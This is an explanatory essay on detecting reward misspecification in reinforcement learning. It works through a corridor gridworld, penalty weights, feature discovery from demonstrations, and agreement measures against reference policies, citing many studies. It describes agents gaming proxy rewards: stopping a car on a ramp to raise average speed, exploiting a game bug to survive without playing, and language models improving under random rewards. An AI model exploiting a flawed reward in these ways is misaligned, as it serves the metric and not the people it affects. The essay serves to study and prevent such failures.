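Hazards are particularly likely to be features of this kind, because a sensible reference policy avoids them. The detour never enters L4 or L5, so the full and reduced rewards agree at every step and their correlation along that route is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy reward by this kind of correlation, measured on a base policy's behaviour. Their definition lets the proxy differ from the true reward by any amount in places the base policy never visits. They also derive a lower bound on the true return, but only for policies that stay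 where the base policy goes, which excludes the direct route.

### "Near-optimal is good enough"

Someone who trusts the full reward can object that the policy is only 2% worse, because the weight of 2 expresses how bad a hazard entry is and the return already includes it. A safe route with two wasted moves takes 12 moves and also earns 88. Anyone who accepts that route but rejects the direct one must think a hazard entry is worse than 2 points, and should correct the reward rather than object to the score.

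The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the direct route has to show either that the full reward is wrong or that its average over the tested runs is the wrong measure.

#### Uncertain weights

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the penalty is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 20. The average penalty is then 3.8, the expected loss is 5.6 points and the direct route scores 93.8%. Someone defending the score can accept this and ask only that the reward use a penalty of 3.8. Because the return is linear in c, the average penalty gives the right expected return, so uncertainty alone doesn't refute the objection.

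A more serious problem is that designers often choose a penalty's weight because it produces the behaviour they want. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that must explore a grid while avoiding holes. When the experimenters lowered the cost of a hole to 2, they had to raise a separate penalty multiplier to get similar results. Neither number measures how bad a hole is. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, likewise notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients to enforce a limit.

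In the corridor, any penalty c above 1 makes a well-trained agent take the detour. A designer who tuned c by watching the agent could have been equally satisfied with 1.5 or 20, but the direct route would score 98.9% at 1.5 and 57.8% at 20. If c was chosen this way, the 2% loss only reflects where the tuning stopped, and the objection has no basis.

#### A limit instead of a price

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a non-negotiable requirement shouldn't enter training as a fixed penalty. A penalty allows the model to trade the requirement against performance, and makes the requirement easy to relax unnoticed, because lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning. A limit such as "no hazard entries" is in the same units as the thing it restricts, and anyone can check that the direct route fails it, whatever the route's return.

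They also show that no fixed penalty can enforce some limits exactly. In their example, penalties below a threshold give a solution that violates the limit, and penalties above it give one that is far stricter than necessary. The same happens in the corridor if the rule allows an average of one hazard entry per run. The best policy under that rule takes the direct route on half its runs, for an average reduced return of 91. A penalty below 1 produces two entries on every run, and a penalty above 1 produces none. At exactly 1, all mixtures of the two routes tie, so the penalty doesn't favour the half-and-half policy during training.

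A strict ban on hazard entries would force an agent to take a 1,000-move detour to avoid a single entry, and few people would want that for a minor hazard. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. Laidlaw and colleagues add that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. This reply therefore succeeds when someone considers the hazard off limits, and an evaluator should find out whether anyone does before looking at the score.

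The benchmark protocol in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* sets a lenient limit on cost. It divides each episode's cost by the limit, 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for two others, and counts a policy as safe if the average over test episodes is at most 1. With a limit of 10 and 20 test episodes, a policy could incur a cost of 200 in one episode and none in the rest, and still count as safe.

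#### Rare harm and changed conditions

Average return has the same weakness. Suppose each hazard entry deducts 100 points, and the agent takes the direct route on 1 run in 100 and the detour on the rest. Each direct run loses 198 points, so the average loss is 1.98 points. The policy scores 97.8%, the same as one that loses 2 points on every run.

An accurate average with the right penalty counts the rare runs correctly if the harms add up, as repair bills do, but not if one disaster is too serious for 99 ordinary runs to make up for. A small test may also give an inaccurate average, since 20 runs would miss the direct route altogether about four times in five.

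The objection is weaker still because the 2% figure applies to only one layout. If the hazard spread from two cells to five, the direct route would score 91%, and the reduced reward would give an agent trained on it no incentive to avoid the hazard.

#### Where the objection wins

If the hazard cells were toll booths, the firm would know the price of each toll and the cost of a minute of driving, and tolls would add up across trips. If the firm also tested the policy on the roads it would use, a route that lost 2% to tolls would be only 2% worse than the best one. Rejecting the policy because its route passes a toll booth would be a mistake, and retraining it might well cost more than the 2%.

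The objection holds in cases like this one, where somebody has established the weight independently of the agent's behaviour, the harms can be averaged, and the tests match the conditions of use. For a school gate, the first two conditions are doubtful at best.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Someone defending a near-optimal policy can also point out that a flawed reward doesn't always produce a flawed policy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs without acting in the environment. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, the policies trained on these rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes beat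 policies trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. The algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions that lead to situations absent from the data. The data are also biased in a helpful way, because a recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly good. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore hops well, whatever the reward.

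The effect goes away when the data include several ways to continue. For a simulated running robot whose recordings all had the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. The algorithms also depended on the reward again when the recordings came from a varied mixture of policies. In the corridor, a sufficiently pessimistic learner that has seen only detours will take the detour even under the reduced reward. If the data also include some recordings of the direct route, it will take that route, because the direct route has a higher return under the reduced reward.

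Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, when training adjusts a model's output probabilities step by step, a reward error on outputs the initial model almost never produces has a negligible effect. The proof covers only a simplified model with a single prompt, and the initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. With their constants set to simple values, an initial probability of about 2 in a million is low enough for one unit of training time, but two units require about 1 in 10 billion. A hazard on the shortest path to the goal is nowhere near that rare. The random policy, for example, enters it 12 times per run.

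Some errors in the reward even help training. Shang and colleagues show that training can stay near an output with a mediocre true reward for an arbitrarily long time, so wrongly giving that output a low reward can speed up learning. Jueng's agents used a different algorithm but had a similar problem when they settled for a pit worth +5. If +5 had been the pit's true value, the false value of −10 would have produced the better policy.

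Language models can improve under random rewards too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from slightly later, when training had moved to more selective data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. When trained on responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one went from 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems to 80% in its best run, though the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points. The earlier one started at 2.5% and never ended above 9.5%. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models.

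Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains in the model Qwen2.5-Math to shortcuts that retrieve memorized answers. Mao and colleagues reply that leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because they found gains on newly generated problems. Under either explanation, the improvement is weak evidence about the quality of the reward.

As a control, Li and colleagues recommend also training the same algorithm on wrong rewards, to find out how much of its performance comes from the intended reward. If a policy trained with all-zero or random rewards scores about as well as the policy under review, the high return is not evidence that the reward is sound.

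## Look for features the reward leaves out

The loss identity only works for a penalty somebody has already thought of, so the evaluator has to find the omitted features some other way. This search should happen before anyone reads a score, because a return of 98% makes people less inclined to look for faults.

Designers often watch the agent instead and adjust the reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. For eight of them, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. This method removes only the faults that show up in the runs the designer watches, and Knox and colleagues warn that the finished reward may have unknown effects in other settings.

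### Making the list

The search for missing features starts with a list of everyone and everything the policy can affect. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues name passengers, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators, among others, and note that the list changes with the vehicle and the region. For the pharmacy van, it includes the customer, the driver, other motorists, people who live along the route and children leaving school. The next step is to write down what a trip could do to each of them.

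The next step is to find which features nobody records, because a reward can only weight recorded ones. Official statistics can be as narrow as a firm's own logs. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, which is the average distance driven before the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. This figure covers two of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list as mattering in driving.

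Finally, a reviewer can ask the designers which features they left out because they were hard to measure. Passenger comfort is a typical example, since a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly. Surveys are unreliable and may disturb passengers, so Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether people use the service again. A rough measure is enough at this stage, and nobody has to decide yet how much weight the feature should get in the reward.

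| Possible outcome of a van trip | Who bears it | What the firm records | In the training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of driving | Firm, customer | Start and arrival times | Yes |
| Passing the school gate at closing time | Children, parents | Position and time, but no map of schools | No |
| Hard braking | Driver, other motorists | Nothing, unless the van has a sensor | No |
| Noise at night | Residents | Nothing | No |

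Each entry should name an outcome, not a way of driving. The van's list should include "passes the school gate at closing time" but not "leaves the ring road". Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

The evaluator can check each entry without training anything. They choose two trajectories that differ in that outcome and in as little else as possible, decide which is better, and compute the return of both. In the corridor, the detour and the route that enters L4 before going up both take ten moves. Anyone who cares about the hazard prefers the detour, but both routes have a reduced return of 90, so the training reward must give the hazard no weight. The direct route would make a poor comparison because it is also shorter.

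### Nine faulty rewards

Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a warning, since it doesn't always cause trouble. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of when faulty rewards cause trouble. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them and scored the policies with the true rewards. The tasks were managing road traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

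"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" distinguishes three kinds of fault. A reward has the wrong weights if it contains the right features but gets their relative importance wrong. It has the wrong concept, which the paper calls an ontological fault, if it measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push traffic onto local streets.

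| Task | Fault in the training reward | Kind | Misalignment? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
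| Epidemic | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues tested led to misalignment, meaning that the true return fell as they trained larger policies. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, so tests on a smaller policy would have given little warning.

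Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the other five faults. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but the difference makes sense, because a feature with too small a weight still restrains the policy a little and a missing feature doesn't. The distinction between a wrong weight and a missing feature is loose, though, since leaving out a political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

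#### The merge

Pan and colleagues found the blocked on-ramp before Laidlaw and colleagues measured it. Their smaller policies merged the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. The larger policies stopped those cars on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why average speed rewards this. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, it drives at 25 and the others slow to 28. If it stops, the others stay at 30.

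| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of all 21 cars | 27.9 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Time for the 20 cars to drive 3 km | 107 s each | 100 s each |
| Time for the last car to drive 3 km | 120 s | No arrival |

A stopped car's speed stays at zero however long it waits, which limits its effect on average speed, but its commute time keeps growing. Stopping becomes the worse choice by average commute time once that car's trip has lasted 263 seconds. An evaluator who had asked who is affected would have thought of the passenger in the stopped car.

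#### The epidemic

The epidemic simulator models a population based on Austin, Texas. Social-distancing rules have five levels, and each day the policy receives test results and raises, lowers or keeps the current level. The training reward covers infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also includes political cost.

The larger policy tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low, so the policy looked good on everything the training reward measured. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues argue could cause unrest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a later version of the task in which the same omission led the policy to keep restrictions high even when infection rates were low. So an evaluator who knows which feature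 is missing still can't predict exactly what the policy will do.

#### Whose cost counts

In the insulin task, the training reward measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger policy's treatment still cost more overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do the reverse, with a training reward that measures money and a true reward that measures health risk. A list of features that starts from the patient would include both cost and health risk.

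#### Faults that did no harm

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger policies shot less, but they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the training reward happened to favour behaviour that also raised the score. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

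"No harm" in the table applies only to larger policies. The study also describes a Riverraid agent trained with too small a penalty for jerky movement, apparently the same fault as in the table. The agent's true return rose at first, then fell with further training. An evaluator who decides an omission is harmless should therefore check again after more training.

A correlation between the true and training rewards also does not show that an omission is safe. Pan and colleagues compared true and training returns over 30 runs of each policy and found that the two usually correlated positively, even where training did harm.

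Pan and colleagues had written the true rewards, so they could see that all five harmful faults lowered the true return. They also tried to detect the resulting policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For a real task, evidence about what a reward leaves out often has to come from people's behaviour.

### When no weighting explains people's choices

If people regularly do something that looks wasteful under the known features, they may care about a feature that the reward lacks. To make this precise, researchers use a noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model of choice:

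P(τ | w, β) = e^(β R_w(τ)) / Σ e^(β R_w(τ′)), summed over all available trajectories τ′

Here R_w(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the feature weights w, and β measures how consistently the person chooses trajectories with high returns. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the one with the highest return.

Most methods fix β and estimate only the weights, w. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate both. They start with equal belief in every combination of w and β. After each demonstration, they multiply their belief in each combination by the probability of that demonstration under that combination. Doubling the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities, so they fix the length of the weight vector at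 1 to make values of β comparable.

If some weighting of the features makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, most of the probability goes to that weighting with a high β. If no weighting does, the probability is spread over all of them at low values of β. Bobu and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did.

In the corridor, suppose a person always goes up at L0, walks along the upper row and comes down at the goal. The alternatives are the direct route and the route through L4 alone. All three reach the goal, so the goal's weight cancels out. With a weight of −1 per move, the model gives this person's route the following probabilities:

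| β | Moves only | Moves and a hazard penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 11% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The person makes the same choice every time, but without the hazard feature the best fit is β = 0, which would mean the person chose at random. With the feature, the fit improves as β rises. A low estimate of β therefore suggests that something is missing, but doesn't show what it is.

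Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weighting. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the model didn't include, confidence was low under every weighting, and combining all the demonstrations lowered it further.

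Once confidence falls below a threshold, someone has to identify the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask for "feature traces". To teach the robot about the laptop, a person places its arm above the laptop and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. For the van, asking the drivers why they avoid the short cut would probably be enough.

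### Where the confidence estimate goes wrong

High confidence doesn't prove that the feature list is complete. In another version of the robot test, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the method inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding it.

A more flexible reward model is more likely to make this kind of error. If the corridor model has a feature that counts cells visited in the upper row, it can fit the detour perfectly by rewarding those visits. A policy trained on that reward would avoid the hazard where it is now, but would walk into it if someone moved it to the upper row. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for expressive models. The remedy is more varied demonstrations, such as some with the hazard elsewhere, because one wrong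 explanation is less likely to fit them all.

Low confidence is ambiguous too, because the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. In one test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The optimal motion lowers the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy and didn't clearly favour any weighting. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weighting. An evaluator can check whether the unexplained choices agree. Random mistakes should vary, but if 12 drivers all turn off before the same street, they probably have a reason.

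A third possibility is that the robot learned the right feature in one setting and can't apply it in another. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this when a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop that has moved since training. The researchers shift the original and corrected paths back to the laptop's old position and estimate confidence again. If a known feature now explains the push, that feature only needs updating for the new position. If none does, a feature is missing. They tried this on a simulated arm with two objects and leave open how to recognize when the model of human choice is wrong.

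People may also neglect a feature that is already on the list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. But a feature may vary widely because the person doesn't care about it, or because they care but were busy with something else. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone, so it names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

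In a study with 12 participants, these new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tests whether the robot's question helps people, not whether the robot can detect the right feature. Still, watching the robot did not help people correct the fault, which is a reason to doubt the trial-and-error method of designing rewards.

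*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with a choice between two trajectories that differ in the neglected feature. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing questions when the robot could ask only a few. Both methods use a language model to screen out features that seem irrelevant to the task. If the model wrongly screens out a hazard, the robot won't ask about it, so a person should review the features the model removes.

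### How much information is missing?

People sometimes act on information missing from the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The confidence estimate would then fall. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the experts acted nearly optimally and measure how much extra information that assumption requires.

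Their method has two stages. It first learns one reward, r(x, a), that explains the actions as well as the recorded observations x allow. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustments:

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The function κ is close to 1 when x is near a chosen point μₖ and close to 0 far from it, so each number z changes the reward for one action in one region. Training penalizes the size of these numbers. The measure of missing information is the sum of their absolute values, averaged over trajectories.

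Benac and colleagues checked the measure on navigation tasks in which they had hidden a known amount of information. With one yes-or-no fact hidden, the size was 1.2 when a single fork depended on it and 1.1 when two forks did. With two separate facts hidden, it rose to 2.7. The adjustments also clustered around the forks, which showed where the records were inadequate.

They then applied it to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure.

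| Recorded information given to the method | Actions matched by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding the weakly predictive measurements hardly changed the size of the required adjustments, while adding the full set more than halved it. An evaluator can use the same comparison to test a list of features the reward may leave out. If adding a column of data, such as school closing times, makes the adjustments much smaller, the drivers were probably responding to it or to something closely related. The settings need to stay the same across comparisons, because the size of the adjustments also depends on the model's assumption about how random the experts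 are.

The remaining 5.63 may reflect bedside observations that are missing from the records. It may also reflect disagreement or error among clinicians, which the method counts as missing information because it assumes clinicians act nearly optimally. Benac and colleagues also expect the method to need much more data when each state includes many measurements.

A method based on demonstrations can find only the features that influenced the demonstrators. If the firm's drivers have always used the short cut, their trips fit a reward that counts only minutes, and the method will give high confidence in that reward. It won't reveal that the short cut passes a school gate, so somebody has to ask who else is on the street.

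## Measure how far the policy agrees with a reference

An evaluator who can't yet name the missing feature can still compare the policy's actions with those of a policy that behaves well. This reference policy may be an expert, an earlier version that people trust or, in a test case, the optimal policy under the full reward. The states where the two policies choose differently show the evaluator where to look for a fault, which a score of 97.8% doesn't.

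### Count ties as agreement

Storing one best action for each state and counting how often the tested policy picks it can flag an optimal policy as wrong, because some states have more than one best action. In the two-row corridor, six of the 17 cells other than the goal have two best moves. Suppose the solver tries the moves in the order up, down, left, right and stores the first one that attains the maximum. A policy that goes right whenever right is among the best moves is optimal from every cell, but it picks the stored move in only 11 of the 17 (64.7%).

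Jueng avoids this by accepting every optimal action. The set of accepted actions in state s is

A*(s) = { a : r(s, a) + γV*(s′) = V*(s) }

where V* is the best value, as in value iteration. Agreement is then the share of non-terminal states in which the tested policy's action belongs to A*(s). Computed values contain rounding errors, so Jueng treats two of them as equal if they differ by less than a billionth.

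On Jueng's 5×5 board with its original rewards, ten agents agreed with the optimal policy in 98.5% of states on average. The board has 20 non-terminal cells, so that is three errors in total. No agent made more than one, and all three were far from the start, in cells the agents had rarely visited during training.

### Choose how to weight the states

Jueng counts every state equally. A more general formula allows for other weights and for policies that choose at random:

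agreement(π) = Σ d(s) × P(π picks an action in A*(s)), summed over all states

The weights d(s) add up to 1. They can be equal, or proportional to how often either the tested policy or the reference visits each state.

In the corridor, the tested policy is the best one for the reduced reward. It always goes right along the lower row but has ties in the upper row. The table compares a version that breaks these ties to the right with one that breaks them downward.

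| Weighting | Ties to the right | Ties downward |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 cells equally | 16 of 17 (94.1%) | 10 of 17 (58.8%) |
| Tested policy's visits from L0 | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Reference's visits, if it goes up at L0 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Reference's visits, if it goes up at L3 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

When ties are broken to the right, the policy disagrees with the reference only at L3, where the policy walks into the hazard and the reference goes up. Going right from L4 counts as agreement, because entering the hazard a second time loses 2 points but saves two moves. The version that breaks ties downward also disagrees in the first six cells of the upper row, where it moves down too early. A run from L0 never reaches those cells, so both versions take the same route and get a return of 88.

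Weighting by the tested policy's own visits therefore best shows what will happen in normal use. Equal weights are useful if the agent might start somewhere else or get pushed off its route. When placed in the upper row, the downward version walks through hazards that the other version avoids, and the drop to 58.8% reflects this difference.

Weighting agreement by how often the reference visits each state can miss the fault altogether. A reference that goes up at L0 never reaches L3, so the policy that takes the direct route scores 100%. Evaluators easily end up with this weighting when they have only recordings of an expert. Arora and Doshi describe such a measure, the share of demonstrated state–action pairs that the learned policy reproduces. If the recording shows the agent going up at L0 and then along the upper row, the version that breaks ties to the right reproduces nine of the ten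 moves and differs only at L0, where going right is harmless.

### Agreement shows where, not how bad

Agreement counts every disagreement equally, whether it loses a fraction of a point or a hundred points. The next table varies the hazard penalty c for the version that breaks ties to the right.

| Penalty per entry (c) | Agreement, all cells equally | Loss of full return from L0 |
|---|---|---|
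| 1.01 | 94.1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2 |
| 20 | 88.2% | 38 |
| 100 | 88.2% | 198 |

Once c exceeds 2, an agent in L4 should leave the lower row, so the policy and the reference disagree at L4 too. After that, agreement stays at 88.2% however large the penalty gets.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a severe case of this. In their sailing task, a boat crosses a grid to a goal in as little time as possible. Moving straight into the wind costs 100,000 points and other moves cost only a few. They compared algorithms that infer a reward from an expert's trips, then checked how often the resulting policy chose the expert's action. These are four of their nine results, each averaged over ten runs:

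| Algorithm | Same action as the expert | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, approximate gradient | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching, one-step gradient | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Policy matching, approximate gradient | 91.05% | −2,035.15 |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate gradient | 85.43% | −395.45 |

The expert's return was −11.76. Two algorithms had the same agreement with the expert, but one matched the expert's return and the other had a return 405 points lower. One move into the wind in about 250 voyages would be enough to explain that gap, and Ratia and colleagues traced most of the losses to a small number of such moves. The policy with the lowest agreement in the table did slightly better than one that agreed with the expert far more often. Ratia and colleagues counted ties as errors, which may be why a policy with the expert's return still differed from the expert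 in 6% of states.

Results like these support Arora and Doshi, who prefer value differences because a wrong action in a single state may decide whether the task succeeds. They argue that comparing the learned reward with the true one would be no better, because rescaling a reward changes its values but not the resulting behaviour, and two rewards that are similar almost everywhere can lead to very different policies.

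For sailing, the case for value differences is convincing. In the corridor at c = 2, though, the value difference is only 2 points, and it would not lead anyone to L3. An evaluator can have both kinds of information by calculating the value lost at each state:

ℓ(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the reference afterwards. At L3 the loss is 93 − 91 = 2. Each wrong action lowers the best return still achievable by ℓ(s), so the losses along a run add up to the whole loss of return:

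J_full(π*) − J_full(π) = Σ (expected visits of π to s) × ℓ(s), summed over all states

For the direct route, this gives 1 × 2 = 90 − 88. Weighting disagreements by value lost therefore produces a value score again, broken down by state. If the weight on the hazard is too low, the loss at L3 will also be too low, so an evaluator should keep the unweighted list of disagreements alongside the weighted score.

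### Correcting one action or replacing the policy

The loss ℓ(s) assumes that the reference takes over after the evaluated action. In practice the tested policy keeps acting, so a correction that looks good under that assumption may do harm.

The downward version of the corridor policy is an example. If the agent goes up once at L3 and then returns to its old policy, it comes straight back down and walks through both hazards. The two wasted moves reduce its return from 88 to 86. If the programmer changes the action at L3 permanently, the agent moves up and down between L3 and U3 until the time limit. With a limit of 100 moves, its return is −100.

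In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in simulated trading. They trained 50 policies that could bet on a price rise, bet on a fall or stay out, with a cost for every change of position. They used a reference computed by dynamic programming to find moments when a policy kept its position but should have traded. By this measure, 49 of the 50 policies were seriously inactive when the noise in the market signal was as large as the signal itself.

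Part of this disagreement was unfair to the policies, because the reference used the signal's whole history and they saw only its latest value. Zeng and colleagues therefore averaged the reference's action values over all situations that look alike to the policy. After this change, 38 of the 50 policies were still marked. They then tested what happened when one of those policies made a recommended trade and went back to its usual behaviour. Trades accounting for 99.3% of the value that the policies had apparently missed turned out to be worse than doing nothing. But when they replaced each policy at every step with a rule based on the averaged values, performance improved in all 50 cases.

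They also found that the number of marked policies is a poor guide to the value missed. When policies saw the last eight signals instead of one, 38 were marked instead of 49, but the average value missed was about the same, at 0.252 compared with 0.243. A statistical filter that combines all past signals into one estimate reduced both, to 23 policies and 0.127.

A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, and the evaluator has to run any repaired policy from start to finish before accepting it.

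### Near-reference revenue from the wrong prices

When there are too many states to compare one by one, evaluators often compare the overall mix of actions instead. Peiying Zhu of Blossom AI and Sidi Chang of Blossom AI Labs tested this approach in two company studies of simulated hotel pricing.

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates two hotels with 100 rooms each. Every day for 30 days, each hotel picks one of seven prices between 100 and 220, and each potential guest books one of the hotels or neither. Hotel B follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms fill up, as the date of the stay approaches and as the market strengthens. Hotel A has to learn to price the way Hotel B does, not to undercut it. It sees its own bookings, the state of the market and Hotel B's last three prices, but not how many rooms Hotel B has left.

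The value score is revenue per available room. The first agent charged 100 every day, filled 98% of its rooms and earned 98.3. An agent that explored more earned about 104 by filling 95% of its rooms at an average price of about 109. In the study's final experiment, Hotel B earned 108.1 by filling 77% of its rooms at an average price of 141. The agent that explored more therefore earned about 96% of Hotel B's revenue per available room at an average price more than a fifth lower, though the comparison is rough because Hotel B's results depend on what Hotel A charges.

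Zhu and Chang tried several remedies. A penalty for undercutting brought revenue to 107.7, compared with 107.1 for Hotel B, but the mix of prices was still distorted and the result depended on delicate tuning. Giving the agent a forecast of Hotel B's price did not help enough either, because the agent still learned to fill rooms at lower prices.

They then dropped the revenue reward and had Hotel A copy the forecast, either by charging the most likely price or by drawing a price at random according to the forecast probabilities. They compared the two methods by adding up the absolute differences between the hotels' shares of each price. This distance is 0 when the hotels' price mixes are identical and 2 when they have no price in common.

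| Result for Hotel A | Charge the likeliest price | Draw from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Same price as Hotel B that day | 78.14% | 69.50% |
| Revenue per room, compared with Hotel B | +1.84 | +0.22 |
| Rooms filled, compared with Hotel B | +1.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Distance between price mixes | 0.0323 | 0.0183 |

Always choosing the most likely price matched more individual decisions than drawing prices at random, but it matched the overall mix of prices less closely. Suppose that in situations that look the same to Hotel A, Hotel B charges 120 six times out of ten and 140 the other four. Always charging 120 matches Hotel B's price 60% of the time but never produces a 140. Drawing 120 or 140 at random with those same probabilities reproduces the mix, but matches Hotel B's price only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

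The uncertainty comes largely from the number of rooms Hotel B has left, which Hotel A can't see. When Zhu and Chang added that number to the forecaster's inputs, the average probability it gave to the true price rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

Whether the likeliest-price policy is worse depends on what the hotel wants. It earned more than Hotel B and copied Hotel B's daily prices more accurately than random drawing did. Random drawing matches Hotel B's mix of prices but not the reasons for it. Hotel B charges 140 because its rooms are running out, while Hotel A charges 140 by chance. An evaluator should decide which kind of match matters before choosing a measure.

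The study's final policy again trains on revenue, with a penalty for moving its price probabilities away from the forecast. It earned 108.2 per room, compared with Hotel B's 108.1, and the distance between their price mixes was 0.0196. Without the penalty, revenue was 3.7 below Hotel B's and the distance was 0.116. The penalty helps a policy that trains on revenue, but drawing prices directly from the forecast came just as close to Hotel B's mix, so by this measure the extra training added nothing. These results come from a single simulator with a competitor that never changes its rule.

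### The right mix of prices and too little revenue

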